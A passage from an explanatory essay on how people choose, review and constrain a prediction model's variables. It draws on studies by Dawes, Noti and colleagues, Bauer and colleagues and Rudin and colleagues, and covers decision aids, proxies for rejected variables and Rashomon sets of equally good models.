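Precision is the share of reviews the model labels positive that are positive. Recall is the share of positive reviews that the model labels positive. Suppose there are 100 positive reviews and the model labels 80 reviews positive, 60 of them correctly. Precision is then 0.75, recall is 0.60 and F1 is 0.67, or 67 on the 100-point scale that participants saw.

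No real model produced the scores. Wu and colleagues invented them so that they could vary them independently of the words' meanings. Some scores agreed with common sense, as when the imaginary model scored 97 with "awful" and 51 without it. Others did not, as when it scored 52 with "amazing" and 94 without it. Participants thought a real program had produced the scores, though the researchers warned them that these were estimates and could be wrong.

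To measure prior knowledge, the researchers took each word's emotional strength from a standard dictionary of positive and negative words. They then fitted this formula to the choices:

L = −1.301 + 1.061·ΔS + 3.464·|P| − 0.621·ΔS·|P|

L is the log-odds that a participant marked the word as relevant, ΔS is the score with the word minus the score without it, and |P| is the word's emotional strength, whether positive or negative. After the researchers rescaled ΔS and |P| to make them comparable, prior knowledge, represented by |P|, had about three times as much weight as ΔS.

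If 1 is the largest value of each rescaled measure, participants would include a strongly emotional word about 85 per cent of the time with the worst score and about 93 per cent of the time with the best. For a neutral word, the same change in score would raise the figure from about 9 to 44 per cent. People therefore paid more attention to the score when they had no strong view of their own, but even with the best score they would usually leave a neutral word out.

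Participants took longer to decide when the score contradicted the meaning of the word. Wu and colleagues also write in their introduction that people became less confident in such cases, but they report no measure of confidence, so the slower answers are the only evidence of doubt.

In a survey afterwards, participants rated the importance of their own knowledge at 4.03 out of 5 and the importance of the score at 3.24. Those who thought the score was more accurate also considered it more important. In a study of model performance by the same authors, the 25 people with machine-learning training saw real scores, and they too gave prior knowledge about three times as much weight as the score.

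The crowdworkers' choices look more like algorithm aversion than automation bias, but they were not necessarily mistakes. They had good reason to doubt the figure for "amazing", because adding or removing one word would hardly ever change a real model's score by 42 points. The experiment shows how people weigh a score against their own knowledge, but not whether they would be right to discount a real score. Nearly everyone knows what "awful" means, and Wu and colleagues expect people to rely more on the score when they know less about the variables, as they might with the technical data attached to an image.

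### Choosing variables and combining them

Psychologists have long asked whether people should trust their own sense of which variables matter. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, argued that experts are "much better at selecting and coding information than they are at integrating it". Selecting means deciding which variables to look at. Coding means recording each one in a usable form and knowing the direction of its relationship to the outcome, for example that higher blood pressure means higher risk. Integrating means combining the variables into one judgement, which Dawes thought a simple formula should do.

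In a 1972 study by Einhorn, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw, and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The ratings had practically no correlation with how long the patients lived. But a regression on the doctors' own coded variables did predict survival.

Dawes also compared people's predictions with those of formulas that used the same variables. The figures below are correlations between the predictions and the outcomes, so 1 would be perfect.

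| Prediction | People | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis in psychiatric patients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades of graduate students | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The random weights varied in size but always had the right sign, so a better test score always counted in a student's favour. Equal weights did even better, and in two of the three rows they beat regression weights estimated from other cases. Regression weights are unstable when data are scarce, and Dawes estimated that they need some 15 or 20 cases per variable to do better than equal weights.

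The exact weights matter less than one might think because different weighted sums of the same variables tend to give similar results. If x and y are uncorrelated and have equal variance, x + 2y and 2x + y still have a correlation of 0.80.

These comparisons are strong evidence that people combine variables badly. They are much weaker evidence about whether people choose variables well, because the people and the formulas had the same variables. The evidence for good choices is mostly indirect. Such crude formulas could hardly work unless someone had picked sensible variables. Harford (2026) makes this point in *The surprising power of simple predictions* about Dawes's formula for marital happiness, which subtracts how often a couple fight from how often they make love. An equally simple formula based on rainfall in Nigeria would have been useless.

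### Expert and automatic selection compared

Testing Dawes's claim about choosing variables requires comparing models with and without human selection, and such comparisons are rare. The Fragile Families Challenge offered a good opportunity for one. In the challenge, 160 teams used data from a long-running study of American families to predict six outcomes in children's lives. The dataset had more variables than families, so an algorithm could easily pick up chance patterns, and advice on which variables to use should have been especially valuable.

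Filippova, Gilroy and colleagues (2019), in *Humans in the loop*, surveyed experts and laypeople about which variables mattered for different outcomes. They used the answers to restrict the set of variables before training, to give the model a score for each variable's importance, or to do both. Restricting the variables made the predictions worse. Models with the scores did slightly worse than models without them.

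Another result from the same challenge is more favorable to experts. Engelhardt, Hardt and colleagues (2020) report that the best submissions were not very accurate and only slightly better than a simple benchmark, a regression on four variables that an expert in the field had chosen.

The two findings are compatible. An expert may name a few variables that carry most of the available information but miss hundreds of others that each add a little. If so, an expert's list is a good starting point, but the model should not be restricted to it. But nobody could predict these outcomes well, so the differences between methods were small, and experts might have more to add in a field they understand better.

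Experiments on sorting text also had mixed results. Wu and colleagues describe work by Raghavan and others, who found that users could identify many of the words that a statistical measure ranked highly. This information improved the model when it had at most 50 training documents. In a study by Das and others, real users' choices helped less than ideal choices would have, and some algorithms that used their advice did worse than algorithms that ignored it. Human selection probably helps most when data are scarce, as Dawes's argument implies, but the Fragile Families results show that even then it may not help.

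People can also choose which of a complex model's findings to add to a simple model. Gadzinski and Castello (2022), in *Combining white box models, black box machines and human interventions*, tried this with 4,445 short-term loans in Britain. They began with a fast-and-frugal tree, a short list of questions, any of which can settle the decision. An algorithm had chosen five of 13 variables for the tree: years in the current job, past defaults, whether the job was permanent, home ownership and savings.

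The researchers then trained ten neural networks on the five variables and plotted how the predicted chance of default changed with each variable and each pair of variables. The plots showed, for example, that a permanent job made default less likely only if the applicant also had savings. They used these findings to make two new trees. In the first, they swapped the order of two questions. In the second, they also added checks for past defaults among people with five to ten years in their job and for savings among people with permanent jobs.

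Both new trees classified 76.6 per cent of loans correctly, compared with 72.6 per cent for the original. Gadzinski and Castello call the improvement significant, but their test gives a p-value of 0.053, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. A lender who approved everyone would have been right about 71 per cent of loans. A logistic regression on all 13 variables, with no human choices, reached 79.1 per cent.

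Despite the gain, the new trees caught fewer of the borrowers who went on to default, 36.4 and 41.9 per cent compared with 63.5 per cent for the original tree. (The paper defines its two error measures inconsistently, but only this reading reproduces the overall accuracy.) Among 1,000 applicants, the second new tree would approve about 100 more good borrowers than the original, and about 63 more who would default. A lender that loses more than 1.6 times as much on a default as it earns on a good loan would do better with the original tree.

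The study is weak evidence for or against expert selection. Gadzinski and Castello chose the additions themselves and did not compare their choices with those of loan officers or of an algorithm that searched for the best additions. They were also working on how to combine variables, which Dawes thought people should leave to a formula.

### Fairness objections

A loan applicant may object to a variable even if it predicts default very well. Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues studied such objections in criminal justice. For *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), they asked 576 people about a program that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime, and whether it was fair for it to use facts such as the defendant's past convictions or the criminal records of family and friends.

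Participants also rated the variables on eight properties. Some concern accuracy, such as whether the information is reliable and relevant to the prediction. Others do not, such as whether it is private, whether the defendant had any choice over it, and whether it results from belonging to a particular group. The researchers could predict more than 85 per cent of a person's judgements about fairness from that person's ratings. People often disagreed about which variables were fair, partly because they rated the properties differently.

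In a related paper of the same year, *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača and other colleagues asked people whether using a variable would be fair if it made the predictions more accurate. Someone who rejects a variable at first but would accept it if it improved accuracy may have doubted that it was useful, which developers can address with test results, but no test result can answer the objection of someone who still rejects it. The researchers also found, on two real datasets, that leaving out variables people considered unfair reduced accuracy somewhat.

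Removing a variable that people consider unfair can make predictions less accurate, but that does not mean the objection was mistaken. Whether a variable is fair can also depend on how the prediction is used. Many people would accept asthma as a reason to give someone a hospital bed but not to charge her more for insurance, even though it might predict illness equally well in both cases.

The two kinds of objection may also need different judges. Dawes describes a 1974 dispute over which bullets Denver police should use. Politicians and campaigners were arguing about particular bullets, which they knew little about. Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should and should not do, and asked ballistics experts to rate each bullet on those points. Weighting the points equally, they found a bullet that was more likely to stop an attacker than the existing one and less likely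 to cause serious injury, and all sides accepted it. A review of variables could divide the work similarly. A doctor can judge whether asthma reflects past treatment, but her training gives her no special authority to decide whether a lender may use someone's postcode.

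## When the machine chooses which variables a person sees

Dawes wanted people to choose the variables and a formula to combine them. Some decision-support systems reverse these roles, so that a machine chooses which variables a person sees and the person makes the prediction. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor assessing a patient's risk of a bacterial infection. She can order only a few tests, and an algorithm picks them. She may follow its choice because it has learned from far more data than she has, or because an insurer pays only for the tests the algorithm recommends. She then reads the results and judges the risk herself.

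The best variables for a model may be the wrong ones to show a doctor, because she may misread them. A new blood test might predict infection better than a throat culture, but she has used throat cultures for years and doesn't yet know how to interpret the blood test. Similarly, many weather apps show humidity, which people generally know how to read, although the dew point is a better guide to how uncomfortable the air will feel.

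### What a variable is worth to the person who sees it

Noti and colleagues work out when showing a variable helps. They assume that the outcome y is a weighted sum:

y = c + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ

Each x is a variable, such as a test result, each a is that variable's true weight, and c is a constant. The variables are independent, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The person has her own weight h for each variable, which may be wrong. If she does not see a variable, she assumes it equals its mean of 0. The algorithm has the correct values of a and h, and its goal is to minimise her mean squared error, the average squared gap between her prediction and the outcome. In the simplest version, her weights never change.

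If she does not see a variable, her prediction misses its whole contribution, ax. Since x² averages 1, this adds a² to her mean squared error. If she does see it, she adds hx where ax would have been right, so the error is (a − h)² instead. Showing her the variable is therefore worth

a² − (a − h)² = 2ah − h²

which is positive only when 2ah > h². The values of several variables simply add up, because the variables are independent and the products of their errors average out to zero.

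Suppose a is 0.5 and h is 0.8. Showing the variable has a value of 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16, so the algorithm should show it. She gives it too much weight, but seeing it still reduces her error for a patient one unit above average from 0.5 to 0.3. Now suppose a is 0.3 and h is 0.7. The value is 0.09 − 0.16 = −0.07, so the algorithm should withhold the variable even though it predicts the outcome. For the same patient, seeing it would increase her error from 0.3 to 0.4.

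When a is positive, showing the variable helps if h lies between 0 and 2a. Giving the variable too little weight is therefore never worse than not seeing it, but giving it more than double its true weight is worse. If she has the direction wrong, and finds a high result reassuring when it should worry her, seeing the variable makes her predictions worse on average.

This result was derived mathematically, not tested in an experiment with doctors, and it depends on the assumptions. In medicine, the most doubtful assumption is that the variables are independent. Weight, height and body mass index overlap so much that the value of showing one depends on which of the others are already on the screen. The value of showing all three is therefore not the sum of their separate values. Noti and colleagues leave correlated variables to future work. A doctor may also do better than assume an average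 value for a variable the screen omits, since she can see, for example, that a patient is overweight.

### Selection under a limit

Screens have limited space and tests cost money, so the designer may set a limit of k variables. The value of a set is the sum of the values of its variables, so the algorithm doesn't have to compare every possible set. It calculates each variable's value, sorts the variables from highest to lowest, and shows the top k, or fewer if some of those don't have positive values.

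Noti and colleagues give an example with three tests:

| Test | True weight a | Doctor's weight h | a² | (a − h)² | Value of showing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.25 | −0.16 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.0075 |

If the limit is one test, the doctor should get test 2, which she reads perfectly, even though a model making its own prediction would use test 1, which has the largest true weight. If the limit is two or three, she should get tests 2 and 3, which gives her a mean squared error of 0.0925. Her error would be 0.14 with no tests and 0.2525 with all three, so a designer who ignored how she reads the results and showed her everything would make her predictions less accurate than if she had seen nothing.

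### When the person learns from experience

A doctor who never sees test 1 never learns to read it. Suppose she learns a test's true weight after using it once. If she sees all three tests every time, her error is 0.2525 for the first patient and zero for every later one. If she sees only tests 2 and 3, her error is 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for each later one, because she always lacks test 1. The smaller set has the lower total error after two patients, at 0.1825, but after three its total reaches 0.2725, and showing all three tests is better.

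Most people learn more slowly. In one version of the model, each use of a variable shrinks the gap between h and a to a fraction w of its previous size. The algorithm withheld the variable with a = 0.3 and h = 0.7 when her weights were fixed. If she can learn and w is 0.5, her weight on it goes from 0.7 to 0.5 to 0.4 over the first three patients, and the value of showing it goes from −0.07 to 0.05 to 0.08. The total value over all patients so far is positive by the third patient. If w is 0.9, the total doesn't become positive until the eighth patient.

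How much the later patients should count is a choice for whoever deploys the system. Noti and colleagues represent it by δ, a number between 0 and 1. Each patient counts δ times as much as the one before, so a high δ means more patience. With this kind of learning, the value of always showing a variable is

a² / (1 − δ) − (a − h₀)² / (1 − δw²)

where h₀ is the weight she starts with. For the same variable, this is positive when δ is above about 0.51 if w is 0.5, and above about 0.80 if w is 0.9. One can also read δ as the chance that she will still be using the system for the next patient. A hospital might then sensibly show different variables to a doctor who is covering for a colleague and to one who will stay for years.

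As δ rises, or as the person learns faster, the algorithm selects variables with larger true weights. Once δ is close enough to 1, it always selects the k variables with the largest weights, however badly she reads them at first.

Noti and colleagues prove that showing the same set of tests every time does at least as well as any other plan, including one that starts with familiar tests and brings in harder ones later. Suppose a plan shows the familiar tests today and switches to new ones tomorrow. If waiting a day was better than switching at once, then waiting another day is at least as good, because by tomorrow the person will read the familiar tests no worse and the new ones no better. The same argument applies on every later day, so the plan might as well never switch.

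The proof relies on the assumption that practice always brings her weights closer to the true ones. But a doctor who sends a patient home may never find out whether he had an infection, and then she learns little from using the test. Learning to use all the tests also makes her less accurate for early patients, while later patients benefit. In the three-test example, her expected error for the first patient is nearly three times as large with all the tests as with only the two she reads well.

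### How displayed weights change people's own weights

Designers can also try to change h directly by showing on screen how much each variable counts in the model. *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) reports two experiments on this. Participants could see all ten variables in the main stages of both, so the results are direct evidence about displaying a model's weights but not about withholding variables.

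In the first, 607 people played an investment game online. In each round, a participant had 10 units of money and saw ten traits of a borrower, such as patience, competitiveness, agreeableness and whether the person had older siblings. The participant could keep the money or lend it. A loan became 20 units if the borrower repaid and nothing if not. The borrowers were real people who had already chosen whether to repay in an earlier study.

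Everyone made ten decisions alone and then 20 with a model's prediction of whether the borrower would repay. The model was right about 69.8 per cent of the borrowers, according to the supplement to the paper by Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz. For 301 participants, coloured bars also showed how strongly each trait counted for or against repayment. The other 306 saw only the prediction. The bars came from LIME, a method that approximates a complex model around a single case with a simple linear formula. Finally, everyone judged the first ten borrowers again without help. Participants learned only at the end whether the loans had been repaid.

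The researchers estimated from people's decisions how much weight they gave each trait. The table shows the effect of the bars, over and above the effect of the prediction:

| Trait | Importance in the model | Change in weight with the bars on screen | Change after the bars had gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness | High, against repayment | +240.0% | +148.6% |
| Patience | High, for repayment | +94.6% | +59.4% |
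| Agreeableness | Very low | −44.7% | No significant change |

At the start, people relied most on agreeableness. They gave it less weight while the bars showed that it hardly mattered, then went back to relying on it. The lasting changes were to the two traits they had already been reading in the same direction as the model. Predictions without bars had no significant lasting effect on any trait.

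The bars also made decisions worse. The two groups began level, at about 60 per cent correct. With the model's help, people who saw only predictions were right 63.1 per cent of the time and people who also saw the bars 57.5 per cent. In the last stage, without help, the figures were 62.7 and 56.5 per cent. (The paper's separate figures for very competitive borrowers and for the rest imply a smaller final gap, of about four points.)

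Most of the damage during the second stage involved the most competitive borrowers. When the model predicted that one of them would repay, people with the bars still refused the loan in 46.5 per cent of cases, compared with 21.2 per cent for people without them. Every refusal seems to have been a mistake, because the shares of correct decisions, 53.5 and 78.9 per cent, almost exactly match the shares of loans granted. The prediction already accounted for competitiveness, so people who saw a long red bar and marked the borrower down again may have counted the trait twice. In the formula above, the bars may have pushed h beyond 2a, although the researchers did not measure this. The pool had only 50 borrowers, so the size of the damage may partly depend on which borrowers were in it.

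In their second experiment, Bauer and colleagues asked 153 people who worked in the German property industry to estimate asking prices per square metre for flats that differed only in city (Frankfurt or Cologne), whether they had a balcony, and the share of Green voters in the district. Each expert first used sliders to say how many euros each of these variables added or took away. They then priced eight other flats either without help, with a model's prediction, or with a prediction and its SHAP values, which estimate how many euros each variable contributed to the prediction. Afterwards, they set the sliders for the first flats again.

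Experts who saw the SHAP values changed their slider settings by €299 on average. The other two groups changed theirs by about €166, whether or not they had seen predictions. The researchers estimated that experts who had seen the SHAP values gave them about 25 percentage points more weight in their final beliefs than the other experts did, and gave their own original beliefs about 25 points less. Experts, too, therefore learned from the SHAP values, but they still gave more weight to their own views.

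They also learned selectively. Their final beliefs moved about 50 per cent more strongly towards the SHAP values when these had the same sign as the original belief, for example when an expert already thought a balcony raised the price and its SHAP value was positive. Beliefs that experts had held with little confidence showed no such difference. Bauer and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information more readily when it fits what one already thinks.

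That is plausible, but agreement in sign is a crude test. A SHAP value of €100 counts as confirming a belief that the effect is €2,000, although it should greatly reduce that estimate. Discounting a model that contradicts you can also be rational, because an expert who isn't sure the model is reliable has some reason to trust it less when it contradicts something she knows well. The first experiment is more troubling because the selective learning went along with worse decisions.

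These results complicate the learning model of Noti and colleagues, in which every use of a variable reduces the person's error. They suggest that people who learn from a display may keep an old mistake or exaggerate a belief that was roughly right. However, Bauer's participants received no feedback on their decisions, so the experiments do not test learning from outcomes.

### Whether to withhold a variable that people misread

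Withholding a valid variable reduces the doctor's control. If she doesn't know about the variable, she cannot reject it, correct its weight or ask why it matters. She has little chance of noticing an omission error, yet she is still responsible for the diagnosis. If the algorithm hides the variable because she misreads it, she also loses the practice that might have taught her to read it.

The case for withholding variables from a doctor is that it can make her more accurate, and her patients have a stronger interest in her accuracy than in how much she sees. Any limit on screen space or tests means leaving something out, and few people feel manipulated by a weather app that shows humidity. Noti and colleagues admit that they have no formal way to distinguish simplifying a problem from manipulating the person who has to solve it. They think the stakes matter, and that it would be worse for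 an algorithm to steer a doctor towards costly or invasive tests that are less informative than others she could have ordered.

The argument from accuracy is weaker than it looks because it assumes that the algorithm has the right values of a and h. In the example with a = 0.3 and h = 0.7, withholding the variable avoids a loss of 0.07. If the true weight, a, were 0.4 instead, showing the variable would bring a gain of 0.07. If only the doctor's weight, h, were different, at 0.5, showing it would bring a gain of 0.05. Noti and colleagues prove limits on the harm from such errors, but the limits grow with the size of the error. When two variables are close in value, choosing the wrong one does little harm.

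The pneumonia model in the previous section had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, so its weight for asthma was negative. A doctor who knows that asthma is dangerous gives it a positive weight. When the two weights have opposite signs, the value of showing the variable is always negative. An algorithm that assumes the model's weights are correct would therefore count the doctor's knowledge as an error and hide asthma from her, and she would lose the chance to notice the model's dangerous mistake.

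Estimating h is difficult too. A developer could ask doctors to set sliders, as Bauer and colleagues did with the property experts, but different doctors would set them differently. Showing a variable with a true weight of 0.3 has a value of −0.07 for a doctor who gives it a weight of 0.7, and 0.09 for one who weights it correctly. If the whole hospital uses a single screen, showing the variable will mislead the first doctor, and hiding it will withhold useful information from the second.

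People can also object to displaying a variable for reasons other than accuracy. In an earlier version of *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2021) worried that displayed weights could reinforce stereotypes, and suggested keeping sensitive personal information out of explanations. A loan officer who reads that a model marked an applicant down for his gender might carry that idea into other decisions. There is some evidence that beliefs spread this way. In the published paper, what property experts learned about Frankfurt and Cologne affected their estimates for Chemnitz, an eastern German city with a very different market and no flats in the model's training data. But if the model still uses a sensitive variable after it is hidden from the officer, she can no longer object to its use.

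If doctors misread a variable, a hospital can train them to read it instead of hiding it from them. They could practise on past cases with known outcomes, so that their early mistakes don't harm current patients. Training makes most sense for variables that have a large true weight and that doctors will use often, which is also why an algorithm designed for long-term results shows them in Noti's model. Training is harder to justify for a test that a doctor orders once a year.

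An explanation beside the variable is easier to provide, but the experiments give only modest reason to expect it to work. Suppose a doctor gives the variable a weight of 0.7, and seeing the model's weight of 0.3 moves her a quarter of the way towards it, roughly in line with the estimate for the property experts. Her new weight is 0.6, exactly double the true one, so the variable no longer does harm, but she would have to move further for it to help. If she reads the variable in the wrong direction, the explanation contradicts her and is likely to have the least effect.

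The system could also leave the variable off the main screen, list it as available, and show it to anyone who asks. This preserves most of the doctor's control, and she knows what is missing. It also preserves the gain in accuracy if doctors open the variable because they understand it. But if the doctors most eager to see it are those who overrate it, the problem that withholding was supposed to solve returns. We can't tell which is more likely from Noti's model or Bauer's two main comparisons. An experimenter could find out with a method that Bauer and colleagues used as a side check, in which participants picked three of the ten traits to see before deciding on a loan. They always saw their first choice, but had only a 90 per cent chance of seeing their second and an 80 per cent chance of seeing their third, which gave them a reason to rank the traits honestly. The experimenter could compare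 these choices with how well each person reads the traits.

There is often less need to choose between hiding a variable and letting the doctor misread it, because a model can combine the variables for her. Noti and colleagues assume that the doctor gets test results but no prediction. If she also saw a risk estimate that already included the blood test, she could benefit from the test without knowing its weight, as Dawes would have recommended. She would then have to avoid counting the test twice, which the investors who saw a long red bar apparently failed to do.

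## Adding constraints and running the selection again

A person who wants to change the variables in the model itself has to turn her objections into conditions for the next selection. The cardiologist in the first section rejected weight, required smoking and allowed at most six variables. The computer must then find the set of variables S with the smallest prediction error, subject to

R ⊆ S, S ∩ F = ∅, |S| ≤ k

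S must contain every variable in the required set R, contain none in the forbidden set F, and have at most k members. Here R contains smoking, F contains weight, and k is 6. The computer can add up to five of the other ten variables to smoking, which leaves 638 possible sets, few enough for it to try them all.

If she had also required the five variables she accepted, they and smoking would have filled all six places, leaving the computer nothing to choose.

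### Conditions for a solver

For a linear model with hundreds of variables, developers can use a mixed-integer solver, which handles yes/no choices together with ordinary numbers. Alexander and Mortveit (2026), in *A Mathematical Optimization Approach for Expert-Informed Bayesian Best Subset Selection*, give each variable a switch z, which is 1 if the variable is in the model and 0 if it is out. The solver then has to

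minimise ½ Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σⱼ βⱼxᵢⱼ)²
subject to −Mzⱼ ≤ βⱼ ≤ Mzⱼ for every j, and Σⱼ zⱼ ≤ k

where M is a number larger than any coefficient the best model could need. If a variable's switch is 0, its coefficient has to lie between 0 and 0. If the switch is 1, the limits are too wide to matter.

This problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every instance quickly. Statisticians long dismissed it as intractable, but *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens* (2015) argues that modern solvers can handle it. According to Alexander and Mortveit, these solvers can find the provably best set with thousands of cases and hundreds of variables.

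The reviewer's other wishes become further conditions:

| In words | For the solver |
|---|---|
| Include smoking | z = 1 for smoking |
| Leave out weight | z = 0 for weight |
| Spend at most £50 per patient on tests | Σⱼ cⱼzⱼ ≤ 50, where cⱼ is the cost of variable j |
| Do not use weight and body mass index together | z for weight + z for body mass index ≤ 1 |
| Higher systolic pressure must not lower the predicted risk | β ≥ 0 for systolic pressure |
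| Average predicted risk for men and women may differ by at most 2 percentage points | −0.02 ≤ Σⱼ βⱼdⱼ ≤ 0.02, where dⱼ is the gap between men's and women's averages on variable j |

Some of these conditions have effects that their wording doesn't suggest. Setting the switch for smoking to 1 lets smoking into the model, but its coefficient can still be so close to zero that it hardly affects anyone's prediction. The condition on systolic pressure may remove a variable. Systolic and diastolic pressure provide overlapping information, so the best-fitting model might give one of them a negative coefficient. If the condition forbids this, the solver will often set that coefficient to exactly zero. The limit on the gap between men and women requires the developer to record each patient's sex, even if the model never uses it.

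Statisticians can also add technical conditions. *A Mathematical Programming Approach for Integrated Multiple Linear Regression Subset Selection* (2017) describes solver formulations that limit overlap between variables and require statistically significant coefficients.

A new condition cannot reduce the smallest error the solver can reach on the training data, because every set that meets the condition was available before. Running the selection with and without the condition therefore shows how much the condition reduces measured accuracy. Sometimes the reduction is zero. *A Performance Investigation of Multimodal Multiobjective Optimization Algorithms* (2024) gives an example of two sets of three variables that differ in one variable and have the same error. In such a case, the user can choose the cheaper set. If her conditions conflict, for example because she requires seven variables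 but allows only six, the solver finds that no solution exists, and she has to relax or drop a condition.

### Rejected variables and their proxies

Forbidding a variable keeps it out of the model, but its influence may come back through a proxy. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are standardised, so that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and so is the outcome:

y = βx₁ + e

where e is noise. By itself, x₁ explains β² of the outcome's variance. The second variable has a correlation of ρ with x₁ and no other connection to the outcome, so its correlation with the outcome is ρβ, and it explains ρ²β².

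If β is 0.6 and ρ is 0.9, x₁ explains 0.36 of the variance. While x₁ is in the model, x₂ adds nothing and its coefficient is about zero. If a reviewer rejects x₁, the next selection can replace it with x₂, which explains 0.81 × 0.36 = 0.29 of the variance, or 81 per cent of what x₁ explained.

Proxies can also work together. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) distinguishes simple proxies, which are single variables, from complex proxies, which are sets of variables that reveal something jointly. Suppose m variables each have a correlation of ρ with x₁ and are otherwise unrelated to each other and to the outcome. Together they recover this share of its explanatory power:

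mρ² / (1 + (m − 1)ρ²)

One variable with a correlation of 0.7 recovers 49 per cent of the rejected variable's variance, but five such variables together recover 83 per cent, slightly more than the single strong proxy. A reviewer who looks only for variables that correlate highly with the one she rejected would miss all five.

This is a familiar problem in lending and hiring, where developers often leave out protected attributes such as sex or ethnicity. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) calls this ineffective because the remaining data still contain information about those attributes. Names on job applications and the combination of sites a person has visited can both reveal gender.

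Whether the proxy matters depends on why the reviewer rejected x₁. If her only objection is that x₁ arrives too late, and x₂ is available at once, she should welcome the replacement. If she considers x₁ unfair, replacing it with a proxy gains her little.

She could forbid the proxies as well, but occupation may reveal an applicant's sex and also contain legitimate information about income. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* proposes finding simple proxies and adjusting their values to weaken the link. One basic adjustment replaces x₂ with x₂ − ρx₁, which has no correlation with x₁. In the example above, this also removes all of x₂'s predictive value, because x₂ was connected to the outcome only through x₁. Adjusting occupation would probably leave some useful information. The developer needs the rejected variable in the training data to identify and adjust its proxies, so deleting it from the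 records makes them harder to find.

### Many good sets of variables

A reviewer can often reject a variable with little loss of accuracy, even when no other single variable is a close proxy for it, because very different models may predict about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a murder. In his example, repeated in lecture notes from Bowdoin College, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of 30, and three of the resulting regressions pass a test of fit and have squared errors within 1 per cent of each other.

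The Rashomon set is the set of all models whose error is below some threshold slightly above the best achievable. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, demonstrate the effect on credit records from the American company FICO, with 23 variables per person. They trained several kinds of model to predict default, then scrambled one variable at a time and measured how much each model's error rose. (A higher AUC again means a better ranking of people by risk.)

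| Model | AUC | External risk score scrambled | Recent credit inquiries scrambled | Share of credit limit in use scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.789 | +18% | +1% | +3% |
| Support vector machine | 0.799 | +15% | +1% | +12% |
| Logistic regression | 0.801 | +2% | +2% | +23% |
| Two-layer additive model | 0.806 | +1% | +8% | 0% |

The AUCs differ by less than the variation between test samples, but the models depend on different variables. The additive model hardly uses the external risk score, but someone who saw only the boosted trees would conclude that a lender needs it.

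One cause is noise. When an outcome is hard to predict, the differences between good models are small compared with chance variation. A model that is right 72 per cent of the time on 1,000 test cases has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so a test of that size can hardly distinguish it from one that is right 73 per cent of the time.

Another cause is overlap between variables. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) shows that overlap also undermines the remedy of counting how often each variable is selected across resamples. If two variables are interchangeable, each may be selected in only half of the runs, and a rule that keeps only stable variables drops both. If smoking is selected in 45 of 100 runs, it could hardly matter, or a proxy could have taken its place in the other 55.

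Rudin and colleagues argue that developers should let people choose from the whole Rashomon set, the set of all good models. Normally, a user who dislikes a model has to explain what is wrong and wait for the developer to reformulate the problem, and she often finds something else she dislikes in the result. They call this the interaction bottleneck. If the computer has already found all the good models, it only has to filter them by the new condition. The user can also recognise a sensible model even if she could not have stated her conditions beforehand.

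Finding the set takes much more computation than finding one model. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) introduced TreeFARMS, a program that finds every good decision tree up to a limit on complexity. A companion tool, TimberTrek, displays the 1,365 best trees for a well-known set of American criminal records. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that finds almost all of the set with far less time and memory. For data with many more variables than cases, *GEMSS* (Henclová and Šmídl, 2026) offers a method that produces a short list of alternative sets of variables. The method is designed to make these sets differ, so that an expert does not get several versions of the same answer.

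Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, use models like Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model, in which each variable has its own graph. They approximate the Rashomon set with an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in which each point is one model. If a doctor wants the risk to rise steadily with age, the computer looks for the model closest to the centre that does this. If that model lies inside the ellipsoid, she can use it and stay under the error threshold.

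Their method also gives the smallest and largest importance a variable has in any good model, which is close to the information a reviewer needs before rejecting it. If the smallest importance is zero, at least one good model does not rely on the variable. If it is well above zero, rejecting the variable will raise the error above the threshold. The dashboard in *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) makes a simpler comparison between the three most important variables in a reference model and the three that most often rank highest across the good models.

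The models in the set are judged only by their error on the same records. In the pneumonia data, a model that treats asthma as raising the risk of death would score slightly worse than one that treats it as lowering the risk. If few patients have asthma, the difference may be small enough for both models to fall under the error threshold, and the doctor can choose the safer one. If every model under the threshold wrongly treats asthma as lowering the risk, she has to go against the data.

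### Expert opinion as a prior

A hard constraint suits a reviewer who is certain. A reviewer who only doubts that a variable matters can instead enter that opinion as a Bayesian prior, a probability that the computer combines with the evidence in the data.

In Alexander and Mortveit's method, the expert states the probability e that each variable belongs in the true model. The solver then has to minimise

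(1 / 2σ²) × (sum of squared errors) − Σⱼ zⱼ ln(eⱼ / (1 − eⱼ))

where σ² is the variance of the noise. At e = 0.5 the logarithm is zero and the opinion has no effect. At 0.8 the variable gets a bonus of 1.39 for entering the model, and at 0.2 it pays a penalty of 1.39.

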